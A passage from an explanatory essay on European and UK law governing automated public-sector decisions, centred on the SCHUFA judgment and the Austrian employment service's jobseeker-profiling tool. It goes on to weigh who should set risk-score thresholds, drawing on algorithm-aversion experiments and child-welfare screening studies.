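European data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions, but not decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. Agencies therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to call their tools advisory. If a score and a threshold settle nearly every case and a case worker only signs the result, courts have to determine whether a person made the decision.

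### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The restriction is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) divides it into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them to a similar degree. A decision that meets all three is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public agencies usually have to rely on such a law.

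An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every result. In 2017, the EU's data-protection authorities advised that human involvement must be real oversight, not a "token gesture".

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would explain its method only in general terms. The bank made the final choice, so it was unclear whether SCHUFA had decided anything.

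On 7 December 2023, the EU court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. The EU judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have made a decision, or get a useful one from the bank, which generally wouldn't know how the score worked. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), reprinted the EU court's reasoning two weeks after the ruling.

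The judgment changed what the word "solely" applies to. A computer always produces the score by itself, so a score meets that condition even when a person acts on it later. The remaining question is how much weight the person gives the score, and the court didn't say how much is too much. It is too much if a poor score leads to refusal in almost every case, but it might not be if that happens in 70% of cases.

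The court also treated the score itself as the decision, although a score doesn't lead to a refusal until someone applies a threshold to it. Suppose an outside body scores jobseekers and passes the results to two employment services. One treats the score as background information, and the other refuses training to nearly everyone who scores below 25%. On the court's reasoning, the outside body makes automated decisions about the second service's jobseekers but not the first's, because the second service applies a threshold that the outside body didn't choose.

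### The Austrian jobseeker tool

The best-known test of these rules in a public agency concerns the Austrian Public Employment Service (AMS). In 2016 it began developing a tool to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It started testing the tool in late 2018 and planned to make its use compulsory from 1 January 2021. The tool used data including age group, gender, education, health impairments, past employment and the state of the regional job market. It sorted people into three groups, which Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) describe in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*.

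| Group | Condition | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A (high chances) | At least a 66% chance of three months' work within the next seven months | Less, because they would probably find work anyway |
| B (medium chances) | Everyone else | The most |
| C (low chances) | At most a 25% chance of six months' work within the next two years | Less, because expensive programmes were thought to help them little |

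The two percentages refer to different events, so they aren't points on a single scale. One set of models estimated the short-term chance and another the long-term chance. Together, the 96 models covered four kinds of jobseeker at twelve points in a spell of unemployment.

One percentage point could determine whether someone got full support, and the developer, Synthesis, gave no guidance on borderline cases. Synthesis said that the agency had chosen the time horizons but did not explain why. Austria's ombudsman board criticised this too.

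The agency and its developer, Synthesis, also explained the thresholds differently. Synthesis reported choosing them to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The agency later said they were meant to concentrate errors in group B, so that fewer people would wrongly lose support.

The later account is more plausible. Let b be the share of all jobseekers who find the required work. Moving a few people with probability p above the threshold raises sensitivity in proportion to p / b and lowers specificity in proportion to (1 − p) / (1 − b). The gain exceeds the loss whenever p is above b, so with calibrated probabilities this method always puts the threshold at b. Thresholds of 66% and 25% would then mean that 66% of jobseekers found three months' work within seven months, but only 25% found six months' work within two years. That is hard to believe, because the people who had found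 three months' work would have another seventeen months to find three more.

Paola Lopez, a mathematician at the University of Vienna, objected that the thresholds came from technical considerations rather than employment policy and could have been very different (Kayser-Bril 2019, *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*). The thresholds imply a policy, whether or not anyone intended one. Under the cost rule, the 66% threshold for group A implies that wrongly withholding help is about twice as bad as helping someone who would have found work anyway (0.66 / 0.34). The 25% threshold for group C implies that giving up on someone who would have found work is three times as bad as spending money on someone who wouldn't. These ratios may be reasonable, but the public could not debate them while the agency presented the thresholds as a statistical result.

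The published accuracy figures didn't help much either. Between 80% and 84% of the people placed in group A found the required work, so 160 to 200 of every 1,000 would have had less support even though they didn't find it. The developer gave no figures for group B.

Most of the public criticism was about gender. One published model deducted 0.14 from women's scores before converting them to probabilities. If a man was exactly at the 66% threshold, a woman with the same record would have had a probability of about 63%. The deduction would have moved her into group B, where she would have received more help. At the lower threshold, a similar deduction would have moved her into group C, where she would have received less help.

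Johannes Kopf, the agency's head, replied that the agency had committed half of its resources to women and that women were underrepresented in group C. He also argued that Article 22 didn't apply, because case workers could overrule the tool. But Catherine Barnard, a law professor at Cambridge, told Kayser-Bril that case workers' discretion "would be no defense" to a discrimination claim. The court cases that followed were about data protection, so they didn't settle that question.

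The rules let case workers assign a jobseeker to a different group than the model had. They had to discuss the calculated chances with the jobseeker and record any disagreement the jobseeker had with their assessment. They were also supposed to consider things the model left out, such as motivation, debt, addiction and housing. Allhutter and colleagues doubted that case workers would have time for all this. The agency wanted the tool to make counselling more efficient, but explaining a classification and giving reasons for overruling it would make each meeting longer.

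### From the ban to the 2025 ruling

On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the tool from 1 January 2021 unless the agency had found a suitable legal basis by then. It gave two main reasons. The authority thought the agency needed a law specifically authorising it to profile jobseekers, because profiling created new information about them, and no such law existed. It also considered the results automated decisions under Article 22, because only internal guidelines gave case workers the final say and it couldn't rule out that some would rely on the score alone.

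The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. It found that existing law let the agency use the data to assess jobseekers. Doing so by computer, it held, created no new kind of information, because a person making the same assessment also has to weigh the facts. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and the agency's binding guidelines left the decision to its staff. The authority had argued that hurried case workers would routinely adopt the calculated value. The court treated this as a question of whether the agency prevented misuse, and considered that question outside the case.

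The authority appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled on 21 December 2023. The court agreed with the agency that a stricter Austrian rule for public authorities didn't apply, because counselling jobseekers involves no official power of compulsion. But it annulled the 2020 ruling because the lower court had misunderstood Article 22.

The judges reasoned that, after SCHUFA, the tool's score would be an automated decision if it was decisive in assigning the jobseeker to a group and that assignment significantly affected the jobseeker. The case worker's formal power to make the final choice didn't prevent this, because the bank in SCHUFA had the same power. Training and instructions might show that case workers didn't rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had made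 no findings about what else case workers considered or how much weight they gave it.

The court lacked the facts to decide whether the Austrian tool counted as an automated decision, so it left the question open, though Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco read the judgment as classifying it as one. If it did count, the court said, the agency would need a law permitting such decisions, and the statute governing the employment service contained no suitable provision. It left the lower court to check whether another legal basis existed.

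A legislature could authorize automated decisions, but perhaps not for a tool that scores people's job prospects. Germany, for instance, allows fully automated administrative acts only where a law permits them and they involve no discretion or margin of assessment. Judging someone's job prospects leaves plenty of room for assessment.

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the agency again on 1 September 2025, this time after examining how case workers were supposed to use the tool. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports the reasons in detail. A personal interview came before every assessment. Case workers were trained to consider what the model missed, and they were authorised "or even obliged" to depart from the calculated value whenever their own assessment differed. They could see an explanation of the classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was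 plausible. The software couldn't overwrite a value they had changed. The agency also tracked changes so that it could step in if case workers were routinely accepting the tool's results, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

The court concluded that case workers' involvement was substantive and found no sign that, despite these arrangements, they would treat the score as decisive. The safeguards are sensible, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened. The tool never became compulsory, so nobody could count how often case workers under normal time pressure would have changed an assigned group. If they had done so only once in a thousand cases, the guidelines and training would have looked much less convincing.

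The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a record kept by the EU research agency Eurofound.

The agency won too late to use the tool. It had deleted all the data and development work in the autumn of 2020, losing most of the about 2.5 million euros invested. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, Kopf says the agency won't revive the tool because too much time has passed, and that anyone building one today would probably use AI instead of regression.

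### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. A tool that controls jobseekers' access to training probably falls into this category. A child-protection hotline tool fits less clearly, since an investigation isn't a benefit that a family applies for.

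An agency can argue under Article 22 of the GDPR that a listed system is only advisory and that its case workers really decide, but that argument doesn't remove its duties under the AI Act. The Act exempts some listed systems that only prepare a decision or perform a narrow procedural task, but never one that profiles people.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

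Article 26 requires an agency that uses one of these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and the assessment must describe how human oversight will work.

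Somebody must therefore be able to override the system, but the Act doesn't require that person to be the case worker who meets the jobseeker. An agency could give this power to a supervisor. The Act also doesn't give the overseer any say in where the threshold is set.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly beforehand, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The 2024 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Until the new rules apply, a dispute about a jobseeker tool in the EU will depend mostly on the GDPR.

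### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

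The UK test therefore depends on what the person did, while the SCHUFA test depends on how much the score mattered. The two will often give the same answer, but they could differ when a case worker studies each file carefully and yet gives the score so much weight that it nearly always decides the outcome. A UK court might find the case worker's involvement meaningful, while an EU court could call the score decisive.

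In the 2023 version of its guidance on AI and data protection, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said that human reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh it alongside other information rather than apply it routinely. If they regularly agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The guidance predates the new Act, but both concern whether the human contribution is real.

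Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK agency may generally make solely automated decisions with significant effects if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The law is much stricter about decisions that use sensitive information such as health data. The Austrian tool used data on health impairments, so a UK agency with a similar tool would need explicit consent or a specific legal justification.

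### A worker who sees only a category

Suppose an employment service in the EU refuses a training place to a jobseeker in its "low" category, as it does to most people in that category. The case worker saw the word "low" but not the score or the threshold.

Article 22 does not require the agency to show the case worker the score. A case worker who sees only the category may still have interviewed the jobseeker and have good reasons to agree with it, in which case the score may not have been decisive. But the result is harder to assess without knowing whether the jobseeker missed the threshold by one point or by twenty. The Austrian court gave weight to case workers' access to explanations and plausibility checks, so an agency that shows only the category could not use that part of the defence.

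The AI Act will make it harder to justify showing case workers only a category, because overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. But the Act doesn't specify what they need to see, and an agency might comply by explaining the category well without showing the score. In the UK, too, the legal outcome would depend on what else the case worker knew and did.

### A worker who needs a committee's approval

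A case worker may see the score and think the jobseeker should get the place, but be unable to offer it without a committee's approval. The Swedish service had a rule of this kind, and Rambjer's data show no departures where it applied.

If the case worker never applies to the committee, no one with the power to change the result has looked at the case. The recommendation then determines the outcome at least as firmly as the credit score did in the SCHUFA case. The Austrian ruling of 2025 does not help the agency, because it relied on each case worker's authority to depart from the recommendation. Under the UK guidance, the case worker lacks the authority to override it, and a committee that never sees the file is not involved in the decision.

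Of the three hard cases, this one is the closest to being settled. The refusal is probably an automated decision in both the EU and the UK if losing the place affects the jobseeker significantly enough. The agency could dispute that the effect is significant if, for example, similar courses were available elsewhere. If case workers may freely overrule the tool when it grants a place, its refusals could be automated decisions while its grants might not be.

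The AI Act wouldn't necessarily prohibit the committee. The committee could serve as the overseer if its members had the training and authority to reverse results and enough time to consider cases. A committee that met once a month and heard two cases probably couldn't oversee several thousand recommendations effectively.

### A worker who may depart but almost never does

Finally, suppose the case worker can give the jobseeker the place without asking anyone, but case workers at the service almost never overrule the tool. Allhutter and colleagues cite research on a Polish profiling system in which case workers could change the classifications but hardly ever did.

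A low departure rate doesn't prove that the tool determines the outcomes, because case workers might have made the same decisions without it. Suppose that in each of two offices, the tool recommends refusing 100 jobseekers and case workers refuse 97 of them. Without the tool, they would have refused 95 of those 97 in the first office but only 60 in the second. The score was therefore decisive for two people in the first office and 37 in the second, but a court that looked only at how often a low score led to a refusal would treat the offices alike.

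An agency could produce better evidence by having case workers record a provisional decision before they see the category, at least in a random sample of cases. It could also ask them why they don't depart from the category. One possible reason, which Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco mention, is that officials may be liable if they reject a recommendation that turns out to be right. A case worker who fears liability has less freedom than the guidelines suggest.

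The EU rules clearly allow a court to look beyond a case worker's formal power to depart from the system's output, but they don't set a departure rate that makes an agency legally safe. The UK guidance puts more pressure on the agency because it must be able to show that reviewers who routinely agree with the output have genuinely assessed it.

The jobseeker may struggle to prove any of this. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled on a man's request for an explanation of his credit score. A lower court had found that the score was an important factor for companies that bought it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that this wasn't enough, because the man's right to an explanation of the score's logic required a specific automated decision about him, not just the possibility of one. A jobseeker at an agency that denies making automated decisions could likewise have to show that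 the score was decisive before getting the information that would help to show it.

The AI Act should make this easier once its high-risk rules apply. When an agency bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone, that person has a right to an explanation of the system's role. The right also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so the jobseeker could ask how the category affected the refusal without first proving that the case worker merely followed it.

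## Whether case workers should control thresholds

European law may require an agency to let somebody overrule a recommendation, but it leaves open who should choose the threshold behind it. The argument for giving case workers a say has four steps:

1. A threshold weighs one kind of error against the other.
2. Case workers know the cases, and they know what an investigation or a refusal does to people locally.
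3. People use a tool better when they can adjust it.
4. Case workers should therefore have a say in where the threshold goes.

Giving case workers a say over thresholds could mean that each case worker picks a threshold, that each office picks one, or that staff help choose a single threshold for the whole agency. Evidence for one of these arrangements may not support the others.

### Whose weights, whose knowledge

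Under the cost rule, any threshold on a calibrated score implies a ratio between two harms. This is a good reason not to leave the choice of threshold to the developer, but it does not by itself show that case workers should make the choice, because managers, politicians and parents can also weigh harms.

The weights also affect whether people or a tool make the better decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges with the PSA, a risk tool for pretrial decisions. When the outcome was missed court dates, the judges did better than the tool alone if a false positive counted at least 1.63 times as much as a false negative, which corresponds to a threshold of at least 62% under the cost rule. Below that ratio, the results no longer clearly favoured the judges. Two officials who weigh the errors differently could therefore accept the same results and still disagree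 about whether to trust the judges or the tool.

Case workers' knowledge of an individual case is mainly a reason to override the model in that case. In Allegheny County, Kawakami and colleagues watched a call screener disregard a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for ten years. Those ten years were a good reason to treat this family differently, but not to change a threshold that applies to every family.

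Knowing the consequences of decisions is more relevant to setting the threshold, but hotline staff may know less about them than the argument assumes. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, asked 12 Allegheny screeners and supervisors about possible changes to the tool. Staff had little or no chance to learn how their decisions turned out, and two of the six who were asked about such feedback didn't want it. One supervisor said of a report that had left the call centre, "Once it's out of here, it's out of my hands." Investigators who visit homes know much more about what a needless investigation does to a family, but Allegheny doesn't show them the score. An agency that wants to use local knowledge would have to consult investigators as well as screeners.

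Staff can also misunderstand the tool. Many in Allegheny believed that reports with more people on them got higher scores. More parents or alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but the model gives the number of children a negative weight. A screener who thought the tool penalised large families might want a higher threshold for them, to correct for a bias that the model doesn't have. Better training could correct much of this misunderstanding.

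### Experiments with adjustable algorithms

The third step has the most experimental support. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid 288 people to predict how 20 American pupils had scored on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to decide in advance whether to accept all the model's predictions unchanged or not use the model. Among the other groups that could use the model, some could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and others could overrule half of the predictions. A second experiment, with 816 people online, limited adjustments to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles.

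*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in which 280 people predicted bicycle rentals. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the maths test again, with 292 people, but let them choose between the model's advice and equally accurate advice from another person.

| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't change its output | Chose it when they could |
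|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova | 66% | 73% |

In every experiment, people were more willing to use a model if they could change its output. How much they could change it hardly mattered. In the online experiment, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its output by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 2. Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants how their model worked, but this made no clear difference to how many chose it.

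The effect may depend on what people can change. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, could only partly reproduce the earlier findings. They found that people became more willing to use a model if they could choose its training algorithm, but not if they could change the facts it used.

People who are willing to use a model may still use it badly. In a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust predictions freely made larger errors than people who had to accept them unchanged. People who could adjust them by at most 10 percentiles did about as well as the unchanged model. In the bicycle experiment, people who could adjust freely were off by 100 rentals on average, compared with about 80 for the model. Sele and Chugunova found that adjustments made predictions less accurate, and that people were less likely to correct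 the worst recommendations than the better ones. Letting people adjust a good model's predictions therefore helps if they would otherwise ignore the model, but can reduce accuracy if they would otherwise follow it.

These participants had no information about the pupils or the bicycles beyond what the models used. If a pupil with a weak profile did very well, nothing on the screen would have shown that the model was wrong. A screener who has just spoken to a teacher is in a much better position to spot such a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. In a blog post about their experiment, Sele and Chugunova likewise say that the balance depends on the person's expertise and access to the inputs.

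None of these experiments let anyone set a threshold. Changing one pupil's predicted score is more like an override. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) comes closer. In that study, eight people used an AI tool to mark arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. Four wanted a higher threshold and one wanted a lower one, but six opposed having a slider to set it themselves. The paper suggests offering two or three approved settings instead.

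Those who wanted a higher threshold for marking arousals in sleep recordings mostly wanted to save time. One explained that adding a few missed arousals was quicker than deleting many false ones. That may be sensible when the person checking the recording can still add what the software missed. But a hotline threshold that saves staff time could leave a child in danger with nobody checking afterwards.

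The experiments therefore support giving people some control, but they are weak evidence for letting case workers set thresholds. If people accept a tool almost as readily with a limit of 2 percentiles as with a limit of 10, an agency could cynically make its tool popular by giving staff a control that changes almost nothing.

### The argument for central control

Supporters of central control also see a threshold as a trade-off between two harms. They conclude that elected officials, or managers who answer to them, should decide how much weight each harm gets and defend that decision in public. They add that the agency should treat like cases alike, and that one budget has to pay for every office's investigations. On this view, the agency should set one threshold, and case workers should depart from it only because of facts about a particular case.

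The invented county illustrates the budget argument. It needs 200 investigations with a threshold of 20% and 400 with a threshold of 8%, so a team that moves to 8% by itself takes investigators away from families in other districts. Allegheny's staff already think about budget limits. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that if staff simply followed the tool, the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers. A supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. But a supervisor who considers the budget one report at a time can't know what other teams need.

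Managers also have less to decide under a fixed budget than the argument implies. When the threshold is set by capacity, whoever decides how many investigators to hire makes the important choice.

Accountability is a better argument, provided that officials really choose the threshold and tell the public what it is. The British police chiefs who reversed their face-matching threshold did so in private. Other officials may not know enough about their own tools. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, interviewed 16 people at three American public agencies, most of them leaders or developers. Some said that contracts gave private companies little reason to be open about how they built and tested their tools. An official who can't find out why a vendor chose a threshold can't properly answer for it, even if the agency has formally approved it.

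Accountability also gives case workers a claim to control over the threshold, because they may take the blame when a child dies after they closed a report. It seems unfair to blame them for following a threshold they had no chance to question. But fear of blame could lead them to prefer a lower threshold than the public would choose, since people rarely blame a case worker for a needless investigation. Their accountability is therefore a reason to hear their views on the threshold, but not to let them choose it alone.

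### One family in two offices

Suppose a family's score of 0.15 is a calibrated probability that a child is in danger. The northern office, with a threshold of 0.10, sends an investigator, while the southern office, with a threshold of 0.20, closes the report. If each district had 1,000 such families, the northern office would reach 150 children in danger and investigate 850 families needlessly. The southern office would investigate none of the families, leaving 150 children in danger without a visit.

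If the difference exists only because the southern staff dislike intruding on families, the children there have a serious complaint, because their protection depends on the opinions of whoever works in their district. A central threshold would remove the difference, although offices could bring it back by overriding recommendations at different rates.

A uniform threshold can also treat different cases as if they were the same. Suppose that abuse causes a child 20 units of harm and a visit causes any family 1 unit. In the north, where families can start a support programme within a week, a visit prevents the abuse half the time. In the south, where the waiting list is long, a visit prevents it only a quarter of the time.

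For the family scored 0.15, the expected benefit of a visit is 0.15 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.5 units in the north and 0.15 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.75 units in the south. The visit does more good than harm only in the north. Expected benefit equals harm at a score of 0.10 in the north and 0.20 in the south, so the two thresholds apply the same principle to different circumstances.

This reply doesn't require case workers to set the thresholds. Head office could set both and publish why they differ. It would still need to learn about the waiting list, probably from local staff, and should then try to shorten it. Otherwise the southern threshold would make poor services look like a deliberate policy, and families in the south would go on getting less protection because their district has less to offer.

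### What staff and leaders say they want

The Allegheny interviews suggest that staff want several things other than control of the threshold. Kawakami and colleagues discussed ten possible changes with them, none of which involved moving a threshold. One of the most popular would have let staff leave people or facts out of the calculation. All eight who saw this idea expected it to help. They wanted to exclude, for instance, dead relatives or a father's prison sentence from ten years ago.

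Changing a score could easily move a report across the threshold, as the edited assessments in Wisconsin did, but the Allegheny staff wanted to make their changes openly. Two screeners at first worried that they weren't educated enough to adjust scores or might do so with bias, but they later suggested showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score. A supervisor wanted a written reason for each change. These safeguards would let managers learn from the changes without having to search for them.

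Staff also wanted to use the powers they already had without getting into trouble. They described monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often they had overridden mandatory investigations. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but some felt they had gone over an unspoken one. One staff member said "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some said they occasionally agreed with the tool against their own judgement. Giving them a vote on the threshold would do little good if they were still afraid to override the tool.

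Others objected that the tool predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years, when they wanted to know whether the child was safe now. Moving the threshold wouldn't resolve that objection, because it wouldn't change what the tool predicts.

In the 2024 interviews, agency leaders and developers who favoured AI tools described trying to "convince" frontline staff of the tools' value. The reasons leaders gave for frontline workers' resistance didn't always match the workers' actual concerns. Some leaders and researchers inside the agencies also had doubts, and said colleagues ignored or questioned them. Participants wanted practical help with involving frontline staff and communities in decisions about AI.

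This evidence comes from a small and probably unusual group. Only three of the 19 agencies the researchers identified as suitable took part, and only two of the 16 people interviewed were frontline workers. Agencies that refuse to talk to researchers may be even less willing to share control.

### Scores without a threshold

Another position is that case workers should see useful information and decide for themselves, with no recommendation or default. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months studying a child welfare agency in the American Midwest. They concluded that algorithms should support workers' discretion, not replace it, and should take more account of families' strengths. A score that measures only risk leaves out strengths such as a grandmother next door who looks after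 the children every evening.

The best evidence for this position is the Colorado trial, in which children suffered less harm when teams could see a score without a default. An agency could also avoid a public argument about the exact number at which a family becomes "high risk".

But each case worker or team would then have its own effective threshold, and the problem of the two offices could arise within a single office. Families would also find it hard to challenge a threshold that nobody had written down.

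A bad score can still mislead people when the threshold is removed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, shown either before or after they made their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their judgements. Removing the threshold therefore suits teams that have time to discuss each report better than a lone screener at the end of a shift.

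### What families could decide

Families and claimants have a different claim to control, because both kinds of error harm them. Parents who have been through a needless investigation can describe how it harmed their family, and adults whom the authorities failed to protect as children can describe the effects of a missed case. Managers and case workers mostly know of these harms secondhand.

Some families might refuse the tool altogether. Asking them whether the threshold should be 10% or 20% assumes they accept the prediction and the use of their records to make it. Saxena and colleagues cite workshops in which Brown and colleagues consulted families, frontline providers and specialists about child welfare algorithms. The algorithms mostly deepened participants' distrust, and Brown's team concluded that better technology would have to come with changes in policy. Refusal is a realistic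 option, since Kawakami and colleagues report that several attempts to introduce such tools in child welfare have failed because of objections from communities or social workers.

If the county refused a tool, however, it would still close some reports about children in danger and investigate some harmless families, and these mistakes might be harder to count. Whether refusal is wise depends partly on how well staff decide without the tool. But families could reasonably reject even an accurate tool if it required the county to search their medical records.

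Deciding who should speak for families is also hard. Parents who have faced an investigation are easier to find than children whom the county missed, and young children can't take part in meetings. A panel made up only of investigated parents might choose a higher threshold than one that included adults who were abused as children. In the 2024 interviews, agency staff said they didn't know which groups to approach, how to build lasting relationships with them or how to deal with the imbalance of power. Most had little or no contact with communities about the design of their tools. None of these studies asked families what threshold they would choose.

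### Three compromises

An agency could let each office choose a threshold within a range set by policy, such as 9% to 11%. The family scored 0.15 would then get an investigation in every office. The range would also limit disagreement between offices, since a 9% threshold implies that a missed child is about 10 times as bad as a needless investigation, and an 11% threshold implies about 8 times. If the experiments on predictions apply to thresholds, even a narrow range might make staff more willing to use the tool.

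Families with a score of 10% would still get different treatment in different offices. The agency would also need enough investigators for every office to choose 9%, or a rule for what happens if there are too few. A wider range would give offices more real control, but would make both problems worse.

A joint panel of staff and managers could instead choose one threshold for everyone. This would meet the objection about unequal treatment and use what staff know about consequences. Officials could approve and publish the threshold, so that someone is accountable for it. The panel might ask each member how many needless investigations are acceptable to find one more child in danger. If five members answered 3, 5, 9, 12 and 20, the median answer of 9 would give a threshold of 10% (1 in 10).

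The panel should use the middle answer, because one member could easily distort the average. If the last member said 100 instead of 20, the middle answer would still be 9, but the average would rise from 9.8 to 25.8, and the threshold based on it would fall from 9.3% to 3.7%.

A panel would not give any individual case worker control over the threshold, and it would achieve little if managers had already decided and used it to "convince" staff. One Allegheny worker said that giving feedback on the tool "does not feel like a two-way street". Staff on the panel would need votes, figures on both kinds of error and written replies to their objections. Families would still have no say unless they had seats too. Even so, this compromise best fits the arguments on both sides, because case workers would help set one policy that applies to every family.

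The third compromise uses two thresholds. By default, the agency closes cases below the lower one and investigates cases above the upper one, and it leaves those in between entirely to human judgement. Allegheny's tool works roughly like this, with extra conditions on age. This reserves staff time for the cases where it is most likely to change the decision.

The cost rule can help set the two thresholds. Suppose a missed child is 9 times as bad as a needless investigation, and carefully discussing a report is 0.3 times as bad. If p is the risk, closing a report without discussion has an expected loss of 9p, and investigating it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The better default is the one with the smaller loss. If discussion halves that loss, it is worthwhile when 4.5p and 0.5(1 − p) are both above 0.3. Staff should therefore discuss reports with a risk between about 7% and 40%, which includes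 the teacher's report at 14%. If discussion removed all of the loss, the range would widen to about 3% to 70%.

The middle band should therefore be narrow if staff add little to the score and wide if they add a lot. Agencies rarely know how much their staff add, but they could find out by having them discuss a random sample of reports outside the band.

Using two thresholds answers the objection that a single threshold doesn't account for what case workers know, but it leaves open who should choose them. Families with scores between the thresholds could still get different decisions from different case workers, and the Douglas County teams found scores in the middle of the scale the least useful. A joint panel could choose both thresholds and regularly compare how offices treat similar families in this middle band. It could narrow the band if the differences came from staff attitudes, and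 keep it if they came from facts the score didn't reflect.
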